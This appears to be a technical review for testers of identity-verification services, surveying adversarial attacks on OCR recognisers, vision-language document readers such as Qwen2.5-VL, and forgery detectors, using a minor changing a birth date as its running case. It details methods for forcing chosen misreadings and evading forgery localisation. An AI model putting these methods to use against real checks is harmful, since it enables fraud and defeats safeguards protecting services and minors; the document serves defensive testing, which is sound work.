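Chen and Xu suggest that success rates were lower with watermarks partly because they always put the mark in the centre of the line. Later that year, in *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) placed the mark over the word they wanted to change. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried, in five fonts, against Calamari-OCR, an open-source CTC recogniser. It also needed about 60% less distortion, measured as mean squared change, than an unconfined attack. Removing a letter was easier than replacing or inserting one, because the network tends to classify a blurred letter as a blank, which the decoder drops.

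When Chen and colleagues moved the mark about ten pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter they wanted to change, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts but stayed at 83% in Courier. An attacker can sometimes change how the recogniser reads a letter without marking the letter itself, so a tester should let the perturbation cover the margin around a field as well as its characters.

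These attacks also work on recognisers that do not use CTC. In *TopoReformer*, Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues (2025) repeated the second watermark attack on three CTC recognisers and two that use attention to find the part of the image relevant to each character. The attack succeeded on 98.9% to 100% of images across the five. When the researchers first cleaned the images with a filter they had designed, the success rate fell to between 44% and 88%.

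### Errors in layout

Many document systems pass the recogniser's output to another model, which labels words as names, dates or totals. This model receives the text, a box marking the position of each piece of text, and often the image. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, tested the effect of altering all three at once. They shifted the boxes, moved the pixels inside them to match and replaced a tenth of the characters. Each shifted box had to overlap the original by at least 60%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they covered.

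The models were scored by F1, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. On scanned forms, combining random shifts of whole lines with the pixel and text changes lowered the F1 of LayoutLMv3, a widely used model, by 28.91 points. Computing the worst shifts instead lowered it by almost the same amount, 29.18 points. The difference was larger when only the boxes moved. Random shifts then lowered F1 by 7.94 points and computed ones by 13.32.

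Nguyen and Le edited the boxes and text directly, which an applicant who submits a photograph cannot do. Their figures show how far earlier errors can spread, but give little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause them. They also used forms and receipts, whose layout varies. On a card with a known template, the software can crop the birth date from a fixed position, so it doesn't need a model to work out which line that is.

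That makes the service depend on finding the card accurately. In tests on *MIDV-500* (2018), a collection of identity documents filmed with phones, small non-adversarial errors in the card's outline made the recognised text less accurate, even with a margin around each field. *An Automatic Reader of Identity Documents* (2020) describes a system that found the card's corners correctly in only 68.57% of cases. A perturbation near the edge of a card might therefore cause misreadings without touching the text. Neither study tested this, but a tester can check by attacking the corner detector separately.

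### From printed pages to identity fields

Identity fields differ from the text in these experiments in length, typeface, background and context. Any test on them also needs a baseline, because text recognisers make mistakes even on unaltered images. *An Automatic Reader of Identity Documents* reports that its system read 92.72% of fields correctly. At that accuracy, a system would misread about 73 of 1,000 fields without any attack.

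Short strings probably help the attacker. Changing a birth year may take one digit, and the experiments on single words and digit strings show that changes this small are possible with white-box access. The 17-year-old at the age check can also choose whichever adult birth year takes the least distortion. Chen and colleagues found that replacing a letter with a dissimilar one took more distortion than replacing it with a similar one (about 43% more in Arial, by mean squared change). Nobody has published equivalent figures for digits on identity cards, but a tester can produce them by trying all 90 ordered pairs of different digits in the card's typeface.

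The effect of the typeface is hard to predict. Regular Courier was the most resistant font in Song and Shmatikov's test, but Chen and colleagues found it the easiest to attack and suggested its thin strokes as the reason. The two teams used different recognisers and different measures of difficulty, so both results may be right. Neither team tested OCR-B, the typeface of the machine-readable zone.

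Patterned backgrounds could help or hinder an attack. Fine coloured lines can hide a perturbation that would show on white paper. Chen and colleagues also found, in one example, that changing a letter on a grey background took 72% less distortion than on white. But a recogniser for identity cards has usually learned from text on such patterns, and may ignore marks that would confuse one trained on clean pages, a difference that could be large. Salaun and colleagues tested recognisers that were not built for identity cards, and found that plain stripes raised the character error rate by an average of 35.9 points, against 4.0 for scattered dots. All four readability experts they interviewed could still read text under vertical stripes. Altering the background is also risky for the attacker, because the authenticity checks may examine the same lines.

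A field on an identity document has no surrounding sentence, so the attacker does not have to make the new text fit a paragraph. The recogniser also has less context to use. The automatic reader was trained on fields filled with random text, so it could not have learned to prefer likely words. Song and Shmatikov point out that language checks are poor at catching altered dates and numbers even in ordinary prose.

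A fixed template may also make perturbations easier to reuse. The words around a date vary from letter to letter, but two cards of the same type show the birth date in the same format and typeface, on the same background, and often with several of the same digits. A perturbation computed for one card might therefore work on another, although differences in angle, lighting and cropping would make this less likely. No published experiment settles the question. A tester with a set of specimen cards can compute a perturbation on one, apply it unchanged to the rest and count how often the recogniser outputs the intended date.

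## Testing a vision-language model that reads documents

A conventional recogniser usually receives one line of text at a time, but a vision-language model can take the whole photograph and a request like "give the holder's name, birth date and document number". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of such systems on standard forms, describes them as a promising way to extract fields without a separate OCR step. An attacker then targets an image encoder and a language model instead of Tesseract's line splitter and decoder. Most evidence on how these models fail under attack comes from business documents and ordinary photographs. In nearly every successful attack on document readers, the researchers could inspect at least the image encoder.

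### From patches to text

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models from Alibaba, is a useful example because anyone can download it and researchers often attack it. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the software first resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. An encoder turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers that describes the patch and its surroundings. A second component merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token, a list of numbers in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the visual tokens and the words of the request as one sequence.

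A card photograph 1,008 pixels wide and 644 pixels high would become 36 × 23 = 828 visual tokens. A birth date 150 pixels wide that fitted within one row would span six or seven tokens, so one token can cover more than one digit, and the model has no fixed link between tokens and characters. Tesseract would divide the same date into 50 slices.

A visual token also carries information from other parts of the page. In four of the encoder's 32 layers, every patch can use information from every other patch, while in the others a patch exchanges information only with patches in the same small window. InternVL2.5, another publicly available model family, cuts the image into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole page. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that in this kind of tiled design, patches in different tiles cannot influence each other inside the encoder.

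The language model writes its reply in small pieces of text. If z stands for the visual tokens, q for the request and y₁ to y_N for the pieces of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

p(y | z, q) = p(y₁ | z, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, z, q) × … × p(y_N | y₁ … y_N₋₁, z, q)

Each piece the model writes depends on the image and on the text before it. The model has also learned from a lot of ordinary text, so its mistakes can look like real values. Where the CTC recogniser produced JUAN, a language model is more likely to write a real month, even if it is the wrong one.

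### Disturbing the visual tokens

The language model gets all its information about the page from the visual tokens. If an attack distorts them badly enough, the answer to any question about the page may be wrong. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack on this idea. The attack compares each token from the clean image with its counterpart from the altered one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then changes the pixels to make the similarity as low as possible. The calculation requires the encoder, but not the language model, the question or the correct answer.

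The researchers tested three models that use the same type of encoder, changing each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, average accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1%. They also proved that the disturbance always reaches the language model if the component between it and the encoder is linear and does not map any direction to zero. The proof does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the language model may ignore the disturbance.

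*Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a more direct attack that alters the tokens themselves. With the signs of randomly selected tokens flipped, Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.8% on a text-reading benchmark. Selecting the tokens by optimisation lowered the score to 15%. An applicant cannot do this by submitting a photograph, but if a service runs the encoder on the phone and the language model on a server, someone who can tamper with the traffic between them might.

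A weak attack can make a model look much safer than a strong attack does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B, which Mei and colleagues had also tested. Both teams used questions from the same collection of ordinary photographs. Fox and colleagues lowered the model's accuracy from 87.4% to 76.8% with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. Mei and colleagues had lowered it from 75.6% to 37.6% with changes of only up to 4 steps.

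Scoring explains part of the difference, because Fox and colleagues accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or was part of one. They also ran fewer rounds of optimisation and did not target the visual tokens. A buyer who sees a small drop in a supplier's test report should therefore ask which attack the supplier used and how long it ran.

### Watermarks on document pages

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, applied the watermark disguise to vision-language models. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page and changed pixels only inside its strokes, which covered about 8% of the page. Like Mei and colleagues, they pushed the visual tokens away from those of the clean page, without knowing what questions would be asked about the page.

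Han and colleagues improved the attack by grouping the tokens by region and giving the most weight to the regions that the attack had disturbed least. Without this weighting, an attack could reduce the similarity of 822 of a card's 828 tokens to zero but leave the six tokens of the birth date untouched. The average similarity would then be 6/828, or 0.007, and the attack would appear complete although the model could still read the date. The change raised the success rate from 87.60% to 96.81% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.69% to 71.93% on InternVL2.5.

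The main test used 5,349 questions on 1,285 pages from DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on the clean page. The attack succeeded if the model then gave a wrong value, an irrelevant answer or no answer. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded the answers. The table shows the success rates for three versions of the same watermark.

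| Pixels inside the watermark strokes | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.01% | 8.90% |
| Random noise of about the same strength | 5.21% | 8.29% |
| Computed perturbation | 96.81% | 71.93% |

The first two rows show that neither hidden text nor the amount of noise can explain the difference. Hidden text is ruled out because the three versions cover the same parts of the page. On TextVQA, whose photographs are closer to a picture of a card on a table, the computed watermark succeeded on 58.31% of questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 55.87% for InternVL2.5.

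To check whether people could still read the pages, the researchers asked 15 volunteers to rate 200 pages each. The volunteers judged all the original text readable in 97.9% of ratings for pages altered against Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% for those altered against InternVL2.5, compared with 98.4% for pages with an ordinary watermark and 99.2% for pages with none. They did not have to type out what they read, so a few characters may have been less clear than they thought. The watermark was plainly visible. An automated service may accept it, but a human reviewer would probably question a passport with "confidential" printed across it.

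The success rate combines errors that have very different consequences in an identity check. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL returned "100,000,000 pounds" when the value on the page was 26,761. A tester should count plausible wrong values separately from missing or unusable answers.

The position of the watermark mattered much more for InternVL2.5 than for Qwen2.5-VL. On 200 of the pages, Han and colleagues compared watermarks placed mainly over text with watermarks placed mainly over empty background. Moving the watermarks from text to background lowered the attack's success rate against InternVL2.5 from 64.13% of questions to 21.62%, while the rate against Qwen2.5-VL rose slightly, from 96.57% to 99.05%. The researchers suggest that Qwen's encoder spreads a disturbance across the page while InternVL's separate tiles help contain it, but they did not test this explanation directly.

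A tester who allows changes only in and around the birth date may therefore miss an attack on a model like Qwen2.5-VL. If the service sends the whole photograph to the model, an attacker could also perturb the surface the card is lying on. Cropping the photograph to the card first would remove that surface, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

The attack also has practical limits. Han and colleagues needed white-box access to the encoder and computed a separate perturbation for every page, which took about 17 minutes on average for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 for InternVL2.5. Resizing the image weakened the attack, especially on Qwen2.5-VL, and the altered pages worked mainly on closely related models.

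### A failure in page layout

Some document readers use the same vision-language model twice. MinerU2.5 (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), designed to convert whole pages into text, first shrinks the page to 1,036 × 1,036 pixels and marks the position of each paragraph, table and formula. It then cuts those regions out of the original image and reads each at higher resolution. When such a system returns the wrong text, it may have misread the characters or marked the wrong regions.

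Han and colleagues attacked the layout stage and ran the complete system on 1,651 pages. They measured the edit distance between the output and the correct text, which is 0 for a perfect transcription and 1 for a completely wrong one. The distance averaged 0.064 with an ordinary watermark and 0.839 with the computed watermark. They then swapped the two stages between the clean and attacked versions of 200 pages.

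| Layout taken from | Text read from | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.847 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.072 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.843 |

With the correct layout, the model read the attacked pixels almost as well as it read clean pages, for which the edit distance was 0.062. Replacing the attacked pixels with clean ones hardly helped if the model still used the attacked layout. On 37 of the 200 pages, the attacked layout contained no regions, so the system had nothing to read. Across all 200, the share of the page's real content inside the marked regions dropped from about 90% to 41%.

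The failure therefore came from the layout stage, not from reading the characters. This is encouraging for services that crop fields from a known card template and don't need a layout model. But the perturbation targeted only the layout stage, and an attack on the cropped fields might do far more damage to character reading. Swapping the stages does not measure that damage. A tester can run the same experiment on a card reader by supplying the correct field positions by hand and counting the remaining errors.

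### Forcing a chosen answer

To pass the age check, the 17-year-old needs the model to return an adult birth date. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tried to make two models return answers chosen by an attacker. The models, Donut and Pix2Struct, are small, older ones that answer questions about a document without separate OCR. The tests used 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attacker knew the model, its image processing and the exact question. An attack succeeded only if the model's answer matched the chosen text exactly.

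When the attack could change any part of the page, it forced a single answer from Pix2Struct almost every time and from Donut just under 80% of the time. The attack on Donut needed larger changes, up to 32 brightness steps per pixel compared with 8 for Pix2Struct. The researchers then allowed much stronger changes, but only within a small square in the corner of the page. The success rate stayed near 100% on Pix2Struct and fell below 20% on Donut.

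Forcing several answers at once was harder. The success rate was already close to zero with two answers on Donut, but fell more gradually on Pix2Struct. An applicant who wants to change only her birth date may not need a second false answer, and the attack usually left the answers to other questions intact. An attack on the visual tokens as a whole, by contrast, damages everything the model reads. Pintore and colleagues also tried to spoil all the answers on a page by averaging over several questions, but the damage did not spread to questions left out of the calculation.

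Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to identity fields. First, the chosen answers were phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry", the same for every invoice. The researchers expect the method to work for any text, including false amounts, but they did not test false amounts. Second, both models read the invoices poorly before the attack, with average similarity scores of 51.27% for Pix2Struct and 41.14% for Donut, and a more accurate model might be harder to steer.

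Part of the difficulty is that the model writes its reply piece by piece. Software that computes a perturbation for a chosen phrase usually measures the probability of each piece as if the model had already written the earlier ones correctly, but in real use the model has to produce them itself. For example, a phrase might have ten pieces, in which the first has a probability of 20% and each of the others 99%. The average loss is only 0.17, which looks like success, but the model will probably start with a different piece and fail to produce the phrase.

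Pintore and colleagues ran into a related problem when the usual loss stopped improving before the models gave the chosen answers. For Donut, they replaced it with a loss that measures how far the chosen piece scores below the model's top-scoring piece at each position in the answer. A chosen piece that already scores highest adds nothing to the loss, so the calculation concentrates on the positions where another piece still scores higher.

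In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in Qwen2.5-VL, using 200 photographs and the target phrase "A coconut." The attack moved the visual tokens towards the target by a roughly similar amount whether or not it worked. The later layers of the language model then strengthened the false signal for some images and suppressed it for others. The model used the word "coconut" in its descriptions of 38 images but never produced the exact phrase.

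They trace the failure to one step, where "coconut" ranked 3,488th among the possible next pieces of text for every photograph, clean or altered. That figure needs checking, because one would also expect a constant rank if the measurement had accidentally left out the image.

A birth date may offer less of this protection. If the card shows 2009 and the attacker wants 2004, the model will write 200 without any help, so the attack has to change only the last digit. A language model is also likely to give a low probability to a coconut in a picture of a bed, but similar probabilities to different birth years. A false digit may therefore be easier to force than an unrelated phrase, though none of these experiments tested this.

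### When the attacker sees only text

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that converts whole pages into text. Their method relies only on the text the model returns. It adds a random pattern to one copy of the image, subtracts the same pattern from another, and compares the two outputs. If one output is closer to the attacker's goal, the method shifts the image toward the version that produced it. The attack made up to 181 queries per page.

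The researchers measured the similarity between two texts as twice the number of matching characters divided by their combined length. They counted an attack as successful only if the similarity to the original output fell to 0.05 or less, meaning almost nothing matched. None of the nine completed pages met this threshold.

That threshold suits a full page much better than a short field. If a model reads "12 MAY 2009" as "12 MAY 2004", ten of the eleven characters still match and the similarity is 20/22, or 0.91. The test would record a clear failure for the attacker, even though the error makes a minor appear to be an adult. The result is therefore weak evidence about small changes to a date or document number.

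Sun and colleagues also tried and failed to replace selected text with text of their choice. In the available runs on Chinese pages, the output did not change. The method relies on differences between outputs, so if both test images produce the same text, the attacker cannot tell which way to change the image. Rounding pixels to whole brightness steps and compressing the image make identical outputs more likely.

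On demonstration pages excluded from the formal test, the model failed more dramatically. One output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated the same passage and copied parts of its own instructions. Another shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters and did not contain the phrase the attacker wanted. A service can catch failures like these by checking the length and format of the output, but those checks would miss a plausible substitution, which the researchers also saw.

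The pilot was small and had no finished comparison with random noise. The researchers also had not yet measured how much the model's output varies when it reads the same clean page repeatedly. A longer attack, or one confined to a single field, might work better. For now, the published evidence is much stronger that attackers with access to the encoder can spoil a reading than that attackers using an ordinary service can make the model produce a false reading of their choice.

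### Short fields and commercial models

None of these experiments measured how often an attack can make a vision-language model return a chosen birth date or document number from an identity card. The closest published figures are for accuracy without an attack. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on 768 images of 30 document types, including identity cards and passports, in which only exact matches counted as correct. Seed-1.6-Vision, one of the general-purpose models in the comparison, scored 70.12%. Tests of attacks on these models therefore also need a baseline from clean images, to separate ordinary errors from those the attack causes.

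Altered photographs have caused commercial models to make errors. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that an existing method steered image descriptions towards a chosen target in 34% of cases on GPT-5-mini and 42% on Gemini 3 Flash. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also degraded the output of GPT-5.4, but notes that attacks computed on other models work less well on commercial ones unless the attacker uses stronger methods. Many different wrong descriptions can count as a successful attack, so these rates do not predict how often an attacker could change one digit in a model's reading of a document. The rates also do not cover the newest models. Han and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade answers but did not attack it.

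A buyer can get more relevant figures by testing with specimen cards. The tester should send the model the same request as the live service, because the wording affects the output, and should have it read each clean card several times to measure how much its answers vary. For each altered image, the tester can then record whether the model returned the intended false value, another plausible value, an unusable answer or the correct one, and whether any other field changed. An altered birth date is most dangerous when the name and document number remain correct, because the record then looks normal.

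## Testing the checks for forged and recaptured documents

Software can put a false birth date in the customer record by misreading a genuine card. If the card is forged, the text reader will copy the false date correctly, but the visual authenticity checks may detect the forgery. These checks make many mistakes even on forgeries without adversarial perturbations, so a tester needs to measure those mistakes before adding perturbations.

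### Traces of forgery

A photo of a screen can show faint stripes, called moiré, because the screen and the camera sensor each have a regular grid. If the screen's rows land 1.05 pixels apart on the sensor, the two grids line up every 21 pixels, so the stripes are 21 pixels apart. Das and colleagues note that the stripes are weaker when the screen has very small pixels. Printouts have their own pattern, because ordinary printers mix colours from small dots.

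Editing a JPEG image leaves traces in its compressed data. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the first save rounds one of these strengths to multiples of 10. A forger then pastes in a digit and saves the file again with a step of 6. In the untouched background, 10 becomes 12, 20 becomes 18 and 30 stays at 30, so the values 6 and 24 never occur. They can occur in the pasted digit, which did not go through the first rounding. A detector can use this difference to find the edit.

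Cameras also add noise, through small imperfections in the sensor and the processing inside the phone. A patch from another photograph or an AI image generator usually has different noise from its surroundings. TruFor, a publicly available detector, looks for these differences with a network trained to extract camera noise, as Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues explain in *FantasyID* (2025). Other detectors focus on the edges of an edit, looking for the abrupt change caused by a crude paste or the slight blur left by careful blending.

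A forged card may also differ from its template, for example in font, stroke thickness or letter spacing. AI editing tools still make obvious mistakes of this kind in some scripts. When Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to replace text on cards, the generated characters were correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields.

The traces a forgery leaves depend on how it reaches the service. A forger who uploads an edited file doesn't have to print it or show it on a screen, so the file has no printer dots or moiré. Printing the edited card and photographing it adds those traces but can hide the ones left by editing. A service that accepts both files and live photographs therefore needs checks for both editing and recapture.

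### Why faint traces are easy to disturb

Black text on a white card may be 200 brightness steps darker than its background, out of a possible 255, while the noise that reveals a pasted digit may amount to only two or three steps. A perturbation of three steps per pixel therefore hardly affects the text but can be as strong as the evidence of forgery.

Developers can train a text reader to ignore small variations in an image, because the letters don't depend on them. Training a forgery detector to ignore them would discard some of its evidence. This also makes forgery detectors harder to protect, since smoothing an image to remove a perturbation may remove traces of forgery too.

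In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared 500 forged photographs with perturbed copies of the same images. The two groups looked nearly identical when plotted by raw pixel values, but they separated clearly when plotted by the features a forgery detector had extracted, because the detector had amplified the slight difference in the pixels.

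### Error rates without a perturbation

Privacy law makes it difficult to publish images of real identity cards, so Korshunov and colleagues made fictional ones. They designed 13 templates in ten languages, added real faces and random personal details, and printed 362 cards on plastic. They captured each card with two phones and an office scanner, which gave them 1,086 genuine images. They then swapped faces or replaced text in the image files, as an attacker might to prepare an injection attack.

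The researchers tested four existing detectors, without retraining them, on 300 genuine images and 1,085 edited ones. They set each detector's threshold on a separate set of images so that it accepted 10% of the edited ones.

| Detector | All edited images accepted | Face swaps accepted | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 4.0% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| TruFor | 4.9% | 34.7% | 62.0% |
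| FatFormer | 6.5% | 24.0% | 92.3% |
| UniFD | 8.3% | 7.3% | 92.7% |

The low figures in the first column mostly reflect the text edits, which made up 935 of the 1,085 edited images. MMFusion and TruFor accepted almost none of these but about a third of the face swaps. The text edits had fairly crude edges, whereas the face-swapping tool blurred the boundary between the new face and the card.

MMFusion's high rejection rate was partly due to a strict threshold. Given one genuine image and one with edited text, it scored the genuine one higher more than 99% of the time. With a more lenient threshold, it could therefore have accepted most genuine cards and still caught nearly all the text edits. It would also have accepted more face swaps, which it scored below genuine images only 61.5% of the time.

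UniFD and FatFormer were designed to recognise entirely AI-generated images, and they shrink every image before examining it. UniFD reduces the shorter side to 224 pixels and then keeps only the central square. In a card photograph of 1,008 × 644 pixels, a birth date 150 pixels wide would shrink to about 52 pixels, and the crop would discard more than a third of the card's width. An edit to one digit may therefore disappear before the check begins, so buyers should ask what resolution a detector works at.

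The DeepID challenge, held in 2025, tested entries on FantasyID and on a private set of 20,000 real documents. Das and colleagues report that 26 teams took part. An adapted version of TruFor did best on the private set. No team located one type of edit to small text fields, the kind of edit a forger needs to change 2009 to 2004. These edits were made with a specially trained image generator and Poisson blending, which merges a patch smoothly into its surroundings. Every team scored close to 0 on them, on a scale where 1 means a perfect map of the altered pixels and 0 is no better than chance.

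Two competitions at a biometrics conference dealt with presentation attacks on identity cards. Das and colleagues give equal error rates of 21.87% and 11.34% for tests on data that differed from the training data. The equal error rate (EER) is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks it accepts equals the share of genuine cards it rejects. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants and 100 forgers, an EER of 11.34% means accepting about 11 forgeries and rejecting about 1,123 honest people. An EER of 21.87% means accepting about 22 forgeries and rejecting about 2,165 honest people. The lower figure may reflect easier images as well as better software.

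A service would rarely run at that threshold, so the competitions ranked entries by a stricter score:

0.2 × BPCER₁₀ + 0.3 × BPCER₂₀ + 0.5 × BPCER₁₀₀

The three terms are the percentages of genuine cards rejected when the detector accepts 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks. The strictest setting, 1%, determines half the score. Models trained on companies' large private collections did much better than those trained on public data, so results for public detectors may understate what a good commercial product can do.

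The test of GPT-5 on forged plastic cards also covered eight other models. Das and colleagues made the forgeries by editing 140 card designs with generative AI, then captured each printed card with four devices. None of the models had been trained on these designs, so the test was zero-shot. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Forged cards accepted | Genuine cards rejected | EER | Genuine cards rejected when 1% of forgeries pass |
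|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2, retrained on card images | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% |
| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% |

Das and colleagues report an APCER above 25% even for the strongest models, though the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is slightly lower. The last column, which is more informative, shows that all nine models rejected more than 70% of genuine cards when the threshold was strict enough to stop 99% of the forgeries. GPT-5 would get 54.1 on the competitions' score, where zero is perfect. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

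EdgeDoc and Sunlight both came from the DeepID challenge, but their EERs here were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their developers had built them to find digital edits in a file, while these forgeries had been printed and photographed again. Good results against injected files are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform against printed cards.

Detectors can do much better on the documents they were trained for. Das and colleagues cite a small vision-language model, trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards, that had equal error rates of 0.93% for Chile and 5.99% for Mexico. They also describe a system that searched 20,448 real-world Canadian cards for unusual groups and found 276 frauds, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. A detector can have a low error rate on known forgeries and still miss unfamiliar ones.

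### Ordinary image damage

Images are also damaged unintentionally when phones compress them, messaging apps shrink them or applicants crop them. Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ADCD-Net*, measured how such changes affect forgery localisation detectors, which mark the altered pixels in a document. They used a large collection of general document images with edited text.

Localisation studies usually report F1, calculated here over pixels. If an edit covers 400 pixels and the detector marks 400, of which 300 are correct, the F1 score is 0.75. DTD, a detector that relies heavily on JPEG traces, scored 0.935 on undamaged images. Shifting the image by one pixel lowered the score by 73.34%, to about 0.25. Cropping 2% from the edges lowered the original score by 67.95%, and shrinking the image to 98% of its size lowered it by 69.28%.

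People would hardly notice any of these changes, but the changes damage DTD because they break the alignment of the JPEG blocks. After a one-pixel shift, each new block overlaps more than one old block, and gaps such as the missing 6 and 24 fill in.

Identity checks can themselves damage the JPEG traces that some detectors depend on. Software that corrects the perspective of a card resamples the whole image, which destroys the original block grid. These detectors should therefore receive the file as it arrived. A tester should confirm this in the live system, because a supplier may have measured accuracy on original files but installed the detector after the perspective correction.

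ADCD-Net, the researchers' own detector, estimates whether the block grid is still intact and gives the JPEG traces less weight if it isn't. It also compares the text with the background, which forgers usually leave unchanged. The same shift, crop and resize lowered its F1 by 22.66% to 25.74%. Across five other types of damage, including noise, blur and compression, it scored on average 20.79% higher than TruFor, the next best. On 1,000 unaltered documents, its false alarm rate was 1.2%, compared with 5.8% for DTD.

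These results are relevant to measuring adversarial perturbations because a forger may be able to evade a detector like DTD by cropping the image, without access to the model.

The tester needs ordinary damage as a control, as in the watermark tests on text readers. Suppose a detector accepts 10 of 200 forged cards as they are, 30 after random noise is added, and 120 after a computed perturbation of the same strength. Noise alone explains 20 of the 110 extra acceptances, and the computed pattern explains the other 90. The tester should also apply the same noise to genuine cards. If the detector starts rejecting them, honest applicants with poor cameras will have trouble even if no one attacks the service.

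### Attacks on forgery localisation

Peng and colleagues tested four localisation models (IF-OSN, MVSS-Net, HDF-Net and CoDE) on collections of edited photographs, using six standard attacks with white-box access. Five of the attacks changed each pixel by at most 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The sixth, named C&W after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed limit but is designed to keep the total change small.

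CoDE was the most accurate of the four models on unperturbed images. Its F1 score fell to an average of 24.3% of its normal value under the simplest attack, which takes a single step, and to between 2.6% and 4.2% under the four attacks that repeat the calculation.

A low F1 score doesn't necessarily help a forger, though. If a perturbation makes the detector mark the portrait when the forger has altered the birth date, F1 falls to zero, but the service still has a reason to reject the card. The single-step attack similarly produced chaotic maps with both false alarms and missed edits. A forger needs the detector to mark nothing, and C&W was the only one of the six attacks aimed at producing an empty map. The table shows its effect on 920 edited photographs from the CASIAv1 collection, before and after the researchers added their defence.

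| Model | F1 without attack | F1 under C&W | F1 under C&W with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-OSN | 0.509 | 0.103 | 0.499 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.431 | 0.176 | 0.453 |
| HDF-Net | 0.339 | 0.108 | 0.302 |
| CoDE | 0.723 | 0.105 | 0.680 |

The defence is a second neural network that adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image before the detector runs. The researchers first trained it to restore the detector's internal features to what they would have been without the attack, then to restore the final map. Under the single-step attack, CoDE recovered to 91.1% of its normal F1 when the network was trained to match the features, but to only 50.6% when it was trained only to restore the original pixels. With both stages of training, CoDE recovered on average to between 94.7% and 99.7% of its normal F1 across the six attacks. On images without a perturbation, the defence lowered CoDE's F1 by about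 5%.

Some of the recovered scores look suspiciously high. On CASIAv1, CoDE scored 0.783 on images that had been attacked in a single step and then defended, compared with 0.723 on the unattacked forgeries. This may be because the researchers computed the attack from the true map of the edited pixels. The perturbation may therefore contain hints about where the edit is, and the defence had trained on perturbations of this type. A forger's perturbation need not contain such hints. The C&W figures are safer evidence because that attack is designed to produce an empty map.

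Peng and colleagues also didn't test the defence against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of it. They computed every perturbation against the detector alone. The defence is itself a neural network, so an attacker with a copy could calculate how each pixel affects the two networks together. The results show that the defence works against attackers who don't know about it. A buyer who is worried about insiders or leaked models needs a test in which the attack targets both networks together.

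*ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, gave the attacker less information. The team attacked three detectors that use the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model for outlining objects. Many recent detectors adapt a large public image model in this way and leave most of it unchanged. The team computed the perturbations from SAM's image encoder alone, with no access to the finished detectors or their training data. The table gives the average F1 on ten image collections, with the range across four attack methods. The last row is the team's own detector, which has a built-in defence.

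| Detector | No attack | Changes of up to 8 steps | Changes of up to 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.246–0.260 | 0.244–0.248 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.353–0.390 | 0.316–0.372 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.261–0.284 | 0.260–0.274 |
| ForensicsSAM | 0.753 | 0.648–0.660 | 0.630–0.642 |

The later study's scores of about 0.25 are not comparable with the near-zero results in the earlier study, because the later study uses a permuted F1. This normally means scoring each map both as drawn and with its colours reversed, then keeping the better result. Reversing an empty map marks the whole image as altered, which scores about 0.25 if 14% of the pixels are altered. AutoSAM and FakeShield may therefore have found almost none of the alterations.

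ForensicsSAM first uses a small network to decide whether an image contains a perturbation. If it does, extra components inside the encoder correct the features. Under attack, these components raised the detector's average F1 from 0.246 to 0.660 and its accuracy at classifying whole images as real or forged from 14.4% to 100%. Accuracy was only 81.7% without an attack, so the detector may be classifying images as forged because they are perturbed. That would suit an identity check, because honest applicants have no reason to submit perturbed images.

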